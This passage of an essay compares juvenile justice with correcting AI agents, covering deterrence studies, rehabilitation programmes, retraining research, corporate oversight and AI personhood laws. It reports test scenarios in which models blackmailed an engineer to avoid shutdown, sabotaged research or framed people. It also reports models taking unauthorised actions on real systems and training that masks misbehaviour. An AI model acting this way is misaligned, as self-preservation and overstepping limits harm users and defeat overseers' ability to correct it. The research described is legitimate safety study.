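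He also looked at how crime changed when teenagers legally became adults. According to *Juvenile Crime Rates are Related to Punishment*, NBER's summary of his paper, violent crime fell by nearly 4 percent at that age in states where juvenile courts were the most lenient compared with adult ones, but rose by 23 percent where they were relatively harsh. One would expect this pattern if young people respond to the punishment they face.

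The same pattern would appear if adult courts simply locked up more eighteen-year-olds. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, point out that yearly figures like Levitt's cannot separate the two explanations. They instead used exact dates to compare arrests for serious crimes just before and just after the eighteenth birthday, among 64,073 young people in Florida who had been arrested at least once before seventeen. On the day they turn eighteen, none of them is yet in prison for a crime committed as an adult, so a sudden drop in arrests that day would have to be a response to the threat of adult punishment.

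The share of arrests that led to an adult prison or jail sentence rose from about 3 to 17 percent at eighteen, and the expected time behind bars more than tripled. Yet arrests fell by only about 2 percent, which could be due to chance, and the data ruled out a fall of 11 percent or more. Lee and McCrary infer that these offenders thought so little about the distant future that a long sentence seemed hardly worse than a short one, which fits the psychological evidence that concern for consequences develops late.

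Prison prevented some crimes in Florida. People arrested just after turning eighteen committed fewer offences over the next month than those arrested just before, because more of them were locked up. A legislator could reasonably defend longer sentences on that ground, but the state would have to pay to hold each offender. If the threat of a longer sentence deterred people, it would prevent crimes without anyone having to serve that sentence.

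The teenagers in the Florida study had all been arrested already, and such teenagers may be unusually hard to deter. Levitt's figures covered all young people, including those who might have considered committing a crime but decided against it. So the Florida result doesn't rule out that the law deters some young people.

The effect was somewhat larger in California. Lovett (2018), in *Do Greater Sanctions Deter Youth Crime?*, estimated that the harsher penalties there reduced violent crime by 10 to 12 percent at eighteen. Lee and McCrary calculate that, if punishment became 10 percent more severe, Levitt's results would imply a fall in violent crime of about 4 percent. For the same increase, Lovett's results imply a fall in crime of 1.5 to 1.7 percent, and Lee and McCrary's own imply at most 1.3 percent. Lovett's estimates and Lee and McCrary's are therefore closer than they first appear,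 and both suggest that longer sentences are a weak deterrent.

Arora's objection, in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment*, is more basic. Researchers who look only at the weeks around the birthday when adult punishment begins will miss deterrence that happens years earlier. A boy who joins a gang at fifteen is investing in skills and contacts that will pay off later. If adult punishment starts at seventeen instead of eighteen, that investment is worth less, and he may never join. Arora tested this idea on recent changes in American states and found that when the age limit was raised, arrests of thirteen- to sixteen-year-olds rose significantly for offences associated with street gangs.

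This is a serious challenge, though police may also have changed whom they arrested once the law changed. Charles Loeffler and Aaron Chalfin (2017) reported a more reassuring result from Connecticut, which began moving sixteen-year-olds into its juvenile system in 2010. They found no clear sign that young people committed more crime as a result. The effect of raising the age remains less settled than the effect of reaching the cutoff age.

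### Two results from one Danish reform

In 2010, Denmark lowered its age of criminal responsibility from fifteen to fourteen, then reversed the change after twenty months. *Lowering the Minimum Age of Criminal Responsibility* (Damm, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares monthly crime rates among fourteen-year-olds before, during and after the reform. The reversal makes this a better test than most, because if the lower age deterred crime, their crime rate should have fallen in 2010 and risen again in 2012.

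Schrøder (2017), describing an earlier version of the research for Aarhus University, reports that the lower age had no general deterrent effect. Among fourteen-year-old offenders whose cases went through the legal system, reoffending within eighteen months rose by 10 percent. The reform was short, and some fourteen-year-olds may barely have noticed it, so a permanent change might have deterred more of them. But the reform's short duration would not explain why those who went through the system reoffended more.

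These two results are separate failures of punishment, with different causes. Deterrence fails before the crime, when a boy does not know the penalty, does not expect to be caught, or does not think about next year. The damage comes after the police have caught him, and may come from missed school, new friends, or teachers and police who now expect the worst of him. The remedies differ too. Keeping a detained boy in his classes might limit the damage without deterring his friends. Telling every fourteen-year-old about the penalty might deter a few, but would do nothing for those already in court.

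A punishment can also deter some people and damage others. Levitt could be right that harsher penalties discourage teenagers in general, and Aizer and Doyle could be right that detention ruins the prospects of many who receive it. A government would then have to weigh crimes prevented now against crimes former detainees commit later. Levitt found no strong link between how harshly a state treated juveniles and how much crime they committed as adults, which seems to conflict with the Chicago results. But he studied everyone born in the same years, and detention reaches only a small share of them, so serious harm to that group could be hard to see in the average.

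Evidence that detention harms children by interrupting their schooling is no reason to treat AI agents gently, because an agent has no schooling to interrupt.

### Which kinds of correction work?

Well-intentioned programmes do not always work. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting groups of teenagers and describing prison life as brutally as they could, to scare them away from crime. A television documentary, *Scared Straight!*, reported that sixteen of seventeen delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards. It had no comparison group, but many other states copied the idea.

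In a 2013 review, Anthony Petrosino and three colleagues gathered nine American trials of programmes that took teenagers to meet prisoners, with almost a thousand participants. In the seven trials with usable results, the visits raised the odds of a later offence by roughly 70 percent. If 40 percent of a group would have offended anyway, about 53 percent would offend after a visit. The trials were small and mostly old, but their results were consistent enough to make the programmes hard to defend. Nobody has established why the visits do harm. Some teenagers may have admired the prisoners, or felt they had to prove they were not afraid.

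Mark Lipsey's *The Primary Factors that Characterize Effective Interventions with Juvenile Offenders* (2009), the broadest comparison of programmes, combined results from 548 groups of young offenders in studies dating from 1958 to 2002. The table shows how average reoffending would change if the rate were otherwise 50 percent.

| Kind of programme | Example | Reoffending, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
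| Counselling | Family therapy, mentoring | 43.5% |
| Skill building | Practice in controlling anger, job training | 44% |
| Several services together | Case management | 44% |
| Restorative | Repaying or meeting the victim | 45% |
| Surveillance | Closer supervision on probation | 47% |
| Deterrence | Prison visits | 51% |
| Discipline | Boot camps | 54% |

The pattern favours correction, but the gains are modest. Even after counselling, more than four in ten teenagers would reoffend. Some methods did better than the average for their category. Cognitive-behavioural programmes, which teach people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them into trouble, brought reoffending down to about 37 percent. Not all the studies assigned people at random, and different kinds of programme often served different kinds of teenager. Lipsey adjusted for these differences where he could, but a trial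 that assigned teenagers from the same group to either boot camp or counselling would be more convincing than a comparison across hundreds of separate studies.

Lipsey also found that programmes that aimed to help offenders change worked about as well in custody as in the community, so a judge who has to lock up a dangerous teenager can still try to correct him. How well staff ran a programme also mattered a great deal, and an ordinary programme delivered carefully could do better than a more promising one delivered badly.

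The benefits were larger for teenagers at high risk of reoffending, who had more room to improve. In the trials that Petrosino and colleagues combined, court also compared worst with the alternatives when most participants had offended before. The teenagers officials are often quickest to give up on may have the most to gain from help.

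## What would it mean to correct an AI agent?

A judge who sentences a teenager may want to deter crime, to incapacitate the teenager, to give him what he deserves (retribution), or to change how he behaves afterwards (rehabilitation).

Suppose the sales agent has posted its forty fake reviews. The deployer can close the agent's accounts and the developer can retrain it, which are obvious counterparts to incapacitation and rehabilitation. It is less clear what retribution or deterrence would mean for software. For each aim, a court would also have to decide whether to act against the agent or the company behind it.

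### Wanting to punish a machine

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2016) argues that robots will increasingly cause harm for which nobody deserves punishment. People who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and experiments suggest that they care more about what an offender deserves than about preventing future crimes. But a robot probably lacks the mental states that blame requires, and its makers may not have intended the harm or knowingly risked it. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but have nobody they could rightly punish.

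Danaher thinks compensating victims is the easier problem, because legislators can make companies pay even when they are not at fault, or set up a fund. Retribution has to match what a person deserves, and he thinks intention, recklessness or gross negligence can justify it but ordinary carelessness cannot. If the child who received the wrong dose had died because the pharmacy carelessly failed to install a cheap program for checking weights, the parents could win damages but would have nobody to punish.

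The law already accepts a small version of this gap. If a four-year-old kills a playmate, he is too young to punish, and his parents may have done nothing wrong. Robots could make such cases common, and Danaher worries that people would then look for scapegoats. Prosecutors might stretch gross negligence to cover programmers. Manufacturers might also shift blame to their robots by building them to look human or to not explain what they are doing. Danaher cites studies in which people held such robots more responsible.

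After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans from a different company, Waymo, and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

One proposal is to make senior executives answer for their robots as military commanders answer for their troops. Danaher thinks this might close the gap but could also be unjust. In 1946 the United States executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' atrocities, although he had allegedly lost contact with them and did not know what they were doing. Punishing only executives who ignored clear warnings, as the Crumbleys and Colin Gray did, would be fairer but would leave part of the gap open.

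Gabriel Lima, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,559 people for *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021). Participants wanted to punish automated systems even though they did not think the systems had mental states and doubted that punishment would achieve deterrence or retribution. They were also unwilling to let the systems own assets or have physical independence, which would leave a court with little to take away.

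Perhaps the victims wanted public condemnation, which a court can provide even if the machine feels nothing. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, call for research into what would satisfy victims, because they fear the law will disappoint the public whether or not it punishes AI. Meetings between victims and the company's managers might help, but Danaher cites evidence that people rarely support such alternatives to punishment unless offenders also get what they deserve.

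In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) take seriously the idea of convicting an AI. They point out that criminal law already punishes corporations, and think a conviction could deter some harm and express society's condemnation. But they conclude that these benefits do not justify the drawbacks and the radical legal changes required. They prefer modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. This seems right, because any deterrent effect would probably work through the AI's owners and makers, whom a court can threaten directly.

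### What would a threat do?

An AI agent can respond to a threat in its instructions, as many seem to have done in Kouremetis's cybersecurity exercises. But a court passes sentence long after the act, and that sentence won't affect a model whose trained values stay fixed unless someone adds it to the model's training or instructions.

Threatening to delete an agent might even make it behave worse. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional scenarios in which some AI models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model reasoned that it had to act because it could not pursue its goal if shut down. Kutasov and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, suspect that Claude treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. If so, a threat of deletion could prompt the misconduct it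 was meant to prevent. However, the scenarios were contrived, and Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero for misconduct on these tests.

Developers are easier to deter, because companies can weigh costs. Suppose skipping a round of safety tests saves $10 million and a regulator has a one-in-five chance of finding out. The fine must exceed $50 million for skipping the tests to lose money on average. But if a start-up has only $5 million, a $50 million fine deters it no more than a $5 million fine. For such a company, compulsory insurance or checks before release would probably work better.

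Incapacitation is much simpler for an agent than for a teenager, because a deployer can cancel an agent's passwords in minutes. But this hurts the people who relied on the agent, such as a pharmacy's customers, so deployers need another way to do the work.

### Which kinds of retraining work?

The best evidence that retraining has corrected an agent is how it behaves in situations unlike its training. An agent may have learned only how to behave in training, just as a boy may learn what his probation officer likes to hear and still steal cars.

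Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main test used fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often the model did any of these. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model reads.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
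| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reasoned about ethics | About 29 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The first set of examples repeatedly showed the model making the right choice in situations much like the test, but it helped only a little. Examples that explained the choice worked far better. The advice examples needed the least text, even though the person in them faced the dilemma and the model only talked it through. The quality of the advice also mattered. The rate was 19 percent when the researchers left out a last step, in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how it should behave.

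The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can hide a problem without solving it. Anthropic had used this kind of training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained without it.

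Blackmail also fell, from 65 to 19 percent in one experiment, after training on documents about Anthropic's principles and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Kutasov and colleagues were studying their own company's models, and they admit that their tests could miss serious misconduct. They also don't claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded it. If the sales agent's training rewarded cheating, its developer would also have to change the rewards.

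Jack Lindsey, who studies what happens inside models at the same company, is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as people intend, often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov's results if some methods generalise and others do not, but a developer then has to test each one. Testing may also be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it writes may reveal less about why it behaved well.

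Retraining looks more dependable when researchers can measure the fault. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to a test the agents had not worked on, to long simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So an order to correct an agent is more likely to succeed if it names the behaviour that must change, and it should require tests that the developer has not trained on.

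### Spoiling a model and repairing it

Retraining can also do damage. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class. This suggests that the model learned something from the deception as well as the bad code.

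A deployer could cause similar damage by retraining an agent to sell more aggressively. It is uncertain how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent effects in only 2 of 12 openly available models and finds the problem concentrated in very large ones. Stopping the training early usually avoided the damage and kept over 90 percent of the improvement at the intended task. But *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found broad misbehaviour in much smaller models, so a small model is not necessarily safe.

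Askin and colleagues also tried to undo the damage. They had trained models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport, in tasks such as giving advice and summarising. Training these models on good examples from almost any of these areas then reduced misbehaviour to nearly zero. For example, good summaries about sport could correct a model trained on bad medical advice.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, show why such recoveries need careful checking. They trained one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to recover after about forty safe examples and to resist the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and training on risky advice could corrupt the retrained model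 again. They tested only one model, but developers could easily mistake a change in style for a change in behaviour.

Developers can also adjust a model's internal activity while it runs, which is more like constant supervision than reform. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a model's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Pushing its internal activity toward honesty made it more honest than it was originally, but 21 to 24 percent of its answers were still harmful.

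### Is the corrected agent the same agent?

A youth worker corrects one teenager at a time, whereas a developer can retrain a model once and replace every copy it runs for customers. This makes a successful correction far more valuable, but a mistake also reaches every customer. The developer cannot replace copies it does not control, so if it has published a model's weights, people who downloaded them can keep using the old version.

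Most of those copies will have done nothing wrong. Sending every boy in a school to a reformatory because one burned down a shed would be outrageous. But if copies of a model have no interests of their own, changing all of them because one posted fake reviews wrongs none of them. That copy's behavior is also a good reason to worry about the others.

Concern for the child's own good limits what a juvenile court may do. A judge could not reasonably lock up a boy for ten years to make another burglary slightly less likely, because he would lose ten years of his life. The limits on correcting an AI agent come from the burden on the company and its users. Some philosophers think that future AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and if they did, deleting or retraining one would need a better justification.

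A changed agent may also no longer be the one that did the harm. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a ninety-year-old winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. Parfit thought the man might no longer deserve punishment, because he has so little in common psychologically with his younger self. Heavy retraining could change a model at least that much in a week.

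It is not obvious what has to stay the same for an AI agent to remain the same agent after it is corrected. A deployer could replace a sales agent's model but keep its name, instructions and sales records, and customers might not notice. Or the deployer could erase the records and keep the model, which would still have the same tendencies.

Retraining may also change only part of how a model behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one of Kutasov's scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered questions about its own beliefs differently from questions about Claude's. Training seems to have improved the character the model usually plays without fully changing how the model acts outside that character.

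These puzzles matter a great deal for retribution, since punishing a new agent for an old one's act would make little sense. They matter less for prevention, because a regulator can test whether the new agent cheats. They don't excuse the developer, which is still the same company after it updates its model.

### Sealed records and public reports

Most American states allow courts to seal or erase at least some juvenile records, so that a teenager's offence does not count against him as an adult. The protection has never been complete. In *Gault*, Justice Fortas called the juvenile courts' claim of secrecy "more rhetoric than reality". But there are good reasons for it. For *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003), the sociologist Devah Pager sent pairs of similarly qualified young men to apply for jobs in Milwaukee. Employers called back 34 percent of white applicants without a criminal record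 and 17 percent of those with one. Among Black applicants the figures were 14 and 5 percent. The applicants with records claimed adult convictions, but a visible juvenile record could plausibly do similar harm.

An AI agent has no career to protect, and secrecy about its misconduct could endanger other people. If one company's agent invents purchases, other companies that use the same model need to know. Retraining the agent doesn't justify sealing the record, because investigators may need it to check whether the correction lasted.

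A useful report also covers what people did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. In three of them, the models had reached the internet because another company had made a mistake in its test setup. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' own tendencies, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Readers need to know about both causes to see that security failed and that better settings alone would not be enough.

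Some confidentiality is still sensible. Reports can expose victims' private information or teach attackers a method, and employees may stay silent if they could lose their jobs for speaking up. A partial solution comes from American aviation, where pilots and other workers have been able to report safety problems to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. Unlike a sealed juvenile record, this system makes the problem public while protecting the person who reported it.

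### Correcting the company

A regulator can order a company to repair a dangerous product or recall it. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about twenty feet while pulling over. The following month, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the software that controlled their response to a crash.

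A software update could make the cars safer, but the recall did not address Cruise's own conduct. The company's first reports to the federal road safety regulator had left out the dragging, and the regulator needed to be able to trust what Cruise told it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million, submit a plan for improvement and accept closer oversight for at least two years. It later admitted to filing a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000.

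The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, because the company had misled users about how it handled those photos. The order took away something Everalbum had gained by deception, whether or not the models were dangerous.

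The FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to harm by an AI agent. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and in one case staff searched an eleven-year-old girl. The FTC banned the company from using facial recognition for security in its shops for five years. It also ordered Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any models built from them. Rite Aid was the deployer, and the order did not stop other shops from using similar systems.

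Deleting a widely used AI model would be a drastic step, since many customers with no part in the harm might depend on it. An order to delete only that model might also leave its faults in others the developer had already used it to train. Askin and colleagues found that a new model can pick up a misaligned model's tendencies even from harmless-looking text, and even when the misaligned model only scored text the new one had written. Both models in their experiments had started as copies of the same original, which may not be true of a developer's successive models.

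American judges can put a company with a pattern of bad conduct on probation. In 2017, a federal judge sentenced the California utility PG&E to five years' probation with an independent monitor, after a jury convicted it of crimes connected with a gas pipeline explosion that killed eight people. During the probation, PG&E's equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, and the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. Judge William Alsup called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" when the probation ended in 2022.

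One failure does not prove that corporate probation is useless, and PG&E might have done even worse without it. The original crimes concerned gas pipelines, while the later deaths came from power lines, so the court had to widen its supervision as new dangers appeared. Probation for an AI developer would face the same difficulty, because the developer's next model may fail differently from the one that brought it to court. The monitor would need to see test results before each release, and a court would need the power to delay the release.

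## Where does the comparison with children fail, and do other comparisons fit better?

Parents stop being liable for their children once the children grow up and answer for themselves. The lawyer Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, considers this a serious fault in the parent-child model. According to Pearson's *Whodunit?* (2026), Scherer fears that an AI system that "grew up" would become a legal person, able to own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Its makers would then owe nothing for what it did, even though they have more control over it than parents have over a child, because they design its inner workings.

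Legislators could answer that they need not copy the whole model. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, so an AI system could have some duties without the rights of an adult. Guardianship doesn't have to end in independence either, since an adult with a severe intellectual disability may have a guardian for life.

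This reply works, but it removes much of what is distinctive about the model. If makers never hand over responsibility, the model reduces to the rule that people answer for what they control, which people can accept without thinking about childhood.

Scherer's objection also understates how much the model assumes. According to Pearson's summary, Scherer holds that children are not legal persons at birth and have only passive rights, such as freedom from abuse. But a newborn can inherit a house and, through an adult, sue someone who damages it. Most lawyers would say that children are legal persons from birth and that coming of age removes limits on what they can do for themselves. A legislature that gave AI agents the full legal status of minors would therefore make them legal persons from the start.

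### Does anyone know how to raise an AI agent?

People have been raising children for thousands of years. Pearson points out that a mother with a difficult child can ask her own parents or friends for advice, while OpenAI has no earlier generation to ask about ChatGPT. Pearson argues that it would therefore be wrong to expect developers or users to answer for AI as parents answer for children.

Inexperience makes it less fair to blame someone for missing an unfamiliar risk, but it is also a reason to take more care. Someone who brings home an animal that nobody has kept before should build a strong fence. Developers can also make up for some of their inexperience by testing a model before they release it.

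The argument is better as a defence of ordinary users, and Pearson mainly uses it that way. Imagine an elderly blogger who uses an AI system to gather news. The system invents a scandal, the blogger posts it without suspecting anything, and the victim sues. Pearson proposes a "negligence shield" that would protect such a user from liability for mere carelessness. The victim would have to show at least recklessness, meaning that the user thought of the danger and ignored it. The shield would not protect someone who

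- has technical expertise in AI
- has already seen the same model do similar harm
- deliberately used a model that was obviously designed to be dangerous.

The developer would pay instead, or the company that brought the model to market if that was a different company. Pearson thinks these companies can prevent accidents more cheaply because they know which requests tend to go wrong and can block those without discouraging harmless uses.

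The shield makes sense for the blogger but could work badly when applied to a business. If the pharmacy whose agent approved an overdose for a four-year-old counts as a user with no expertise in AI, it would owe nothing for carelessly leaving out a simple check on patients' weights. The developer would pay, although it may not have known that the check was missing. Pearson's scheme has no separate category for deployers, who often could most easily have prevented the harm.

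Pearson also suggests that a company could remove the shield by making new users complete a tutorial about the model's faults, and counts this as a benefit because it would encourage honesty. But a short tutorial would hardly make the blogger an expert. A company could use one to pass liability back to its customers at almost no cost, much as companies now use terms and conditions that few people read.

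Pearson finds some judicial support in *United States v. Cohen* (2024). The judge declined to impose sanctions over court cases that Google's chatbot Bard had invented, because the person at fault had acted in good faith. That decision concerned punishment for misleading a court, and a judge might reasonably be less forgiving if a bystander had lost money and wanted it back.

### Profit, and the child's own future

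Parents spend a great deal on their children and rarely get it back, whereas companies use AI agents to make money. Suppose that each year an agent earns a shop $500,000 and does $600,000 of harm to other people. If the shop has to pay for the harm, it will replace the agent or stop using it. If the victims bear the loss, the shop has a financial reason to keep using the agent, even though the harm exceeds the earnings.

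In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues for liability without fault partly because whoever controls an agent decides how much to use it as well as how careful to be. Negligence law deals mostly with care. A shop that supervises its agent properly could still use it for far too many risky jobs, and liability for all the resulting harm would give the shop a reason to use the agent less.

However, profit has not always been enough to make someone liable. The common law gave parents a right to their children's wages but did not make them pay for every wrong their children did. The argument for liability based on profit is more persuasive when the company that profits from an agent also chooses its work and can insure against its mistakes.

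Leniency towards children also protects their future, but as far as anyone knows, an AI agent has no comparable future to protect. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) says that AI is not "a stakeholder with interests of its own". *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) leaves the question more open, and asks whether AI systems could have the kind of value that entitles children to protection.

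*Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes a survey that asked 582 AI researchers how likely it is that, within ten years, some AI systems will have inner experiences of some kind. The median answer was between 25 and 30 percent. Even if that happened, it would not follow that deployers should pay victims less, because courts are lenient with a child for the child's own sake, and that gives them no reason to be lenient with a careless parent.

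### Could an AI agent come of age?

In most places a person becomes an adult at eighteen, whether or not he is ready. A fixed age is easy to apply and makes everyone's legal status clear, but many American states let courts make exceptions for individuals. In California, for example, a minor as young as fourteen can ask a court for emancipation, which gives him many of an adult's rights. To qualify, he must live apart from his parents with their consent and manage his own money.

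Age is a poor guide to an AI agent's abilities, so a hearing like the one in California is more promising. A court or regulator could examine a particular agent, but it would have to consider the agent's assets as well as its abilities. A teenager who wins emancipation has an income that his creditors can reach. Most agents own nothing, so even if one passed every test of judgment, a person it injured would still have nobody to collect compensation from.

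An emancipation hearing would also assess only one version of the agent, and an update could change its behaviour the following month. An agent that is good at one job may be bad at a closely related one. A driving licence is a better model than emancipation because it covers one activity and the authorities can take it away. A hospital might let an agent approve adults' prescriptions without a pharmacist's review after it passed a demanding test, but still require a pharmacist to check children's. Passing the test would justify less supervision, but not releasing the hospital from liability unless someone else had agreed to accept it.

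Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that as agents become more complex, people might treat them first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. Burgess thinks this could become necessary because different people may own and run different parts of an agent, so that nobody can trace a decision to any one of them. This is a real difficulty for courts, but it has no bearing on whether the agent understood what it was doing or could pay for any harm. Burgess also gives no test for deciding when an agent has reached the next stage.

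In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) found that AI systems currently count as objects, not persons, everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. They also distinguish two kinds of legal person that debates about AI often confuse: fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates and can abolish, and natural persons, such as human beings, whom the law recognises because of what they already are. Only natural persons grow up. If legislators made an AI agent a person simply so that victims could sue it, it would be more like a company, and its maturity would hardly matter.

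Alexander and colleagues expect that treating every AI system as an object will become harder, for instance when people want to marry companion robots or leave them money. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, the former federal judge Forrest (2024) also expects courts to face such questions, and calls legal personhood a flexible and political concept.

### State laws against AI personhood

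Some American legislators have tried to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) reports that Idaho became the first state to rule out personhood for AI, in 2022, and that Utah followed in 2024. Tennessee's legislature passed a similar bill in 2026, and the governor signed it that April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026*. Some lists include North Dakota, but Liebman found that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill.

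The early laws had little to do with accidents. The Idaho and Utah laws also deny personhood to animals and the natural environment, and Liebman sees them as a reaction to campaigns for animal rights and the rights of nature. Idaho's sponsor warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves.

More recent bills are often about blame. Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, describes a bill meant to stop people from using "the AI did it" as a defense. The bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would also declare AI systems "nonsentient". Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Its sponsor said that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. In September, James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would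 ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic legislator in Kentucky, was proposing a similar rule, which would also prevent people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

Scherer's worry about makers escaping liability is a good reason for such laws, but even without them, courts can reject a company's attempt to blame its AI. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a man about discounts for bereaved travellers, and he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

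Denying personhood also doesn't guarantee that a victim is compensated. A deployer in Idaho cannot argue that the victim should sue its agent instead, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care. A more precise California law, passed in 2025, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It keeps other defences available and doesn't address what AI systems are or might become.

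The Regulatory Review mainly criticizes the state bans for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing them as the science changes. It suggests that legislators could have banned AI personhood for ten years and then reconsidered. This seems a modest request, since a temporary ban would stop companies from blaming their software just as well as a permanent one. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June 2026.

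### One false story about kettles

Even if AI agents remain objects, courts need a way to decide who pays. Suppose a kitchen shop uses an agent to write and publish its advertising. The agent publishes a false story that a rival's kettles catch fire, and the rival loses $200,000 in sales. The agent has never done anything like this before, and the shop chose and supervised it with reasonable care. A court that treated the shop like a careful American parent might give the rival little or nothing, but other comparisons lead to different results.

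**Animals.** Under the traditional common law, the keeper of a wild animal pays for any harm it does, however tame it seemed, but the owner of a pet pays only if he knew, or should have known, that it was dangerous. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, gives the example of a farmer whose animal, Fang, kills two of a neighbour's chickens. The farmer pays if Fang is a wolf, but may not if Fang is a Chihuahua that has never been violent. Lawyers sometimes call the rule for pets the "one free bite" rule, though many American states now make dog owners pay for a first bite too.

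Scherer suggested that courts might treat especially risky systems, such as autonomous weapons, like wild animals, and systems with a good safety record like pets. The shop's agent would probably count as a pet, so the rival would get nothing for the agent's first false story, because the shop had no warning that the agent might do this. This rule is reasonable for dogs, since each dog has its own temperament, but it works badly for copies of one model. If ten thousand shops used the same agent and each was excused for the first harm, the agent could do ten thousand harms before any shop had to pay. A court could avoid this by treating a harm by one copy as a warning to everyone who should have heard about it.

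A court would then have to decide which harms count as the same kind. A shop that knew its agent had posted fake reviews might argue that it had no reason to expect a false story about fires. Pearson discusses a proposal by Hilyard Nichols that would give the developer the free bite, and notes that Nichols himself thought AI harms might be hard to sort into categories.

A group at Harvard sorts AI agents in more detail. Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at the law school, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that the group divides agents into four types by how dangerous they are and how closely they are tied to a responsible owner.

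| | Has a responsible owner | Has no responsible owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian, such as Air Canada's chatbot | Fox, such as an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull, such as a military AI system | Wolf, such as an agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets |

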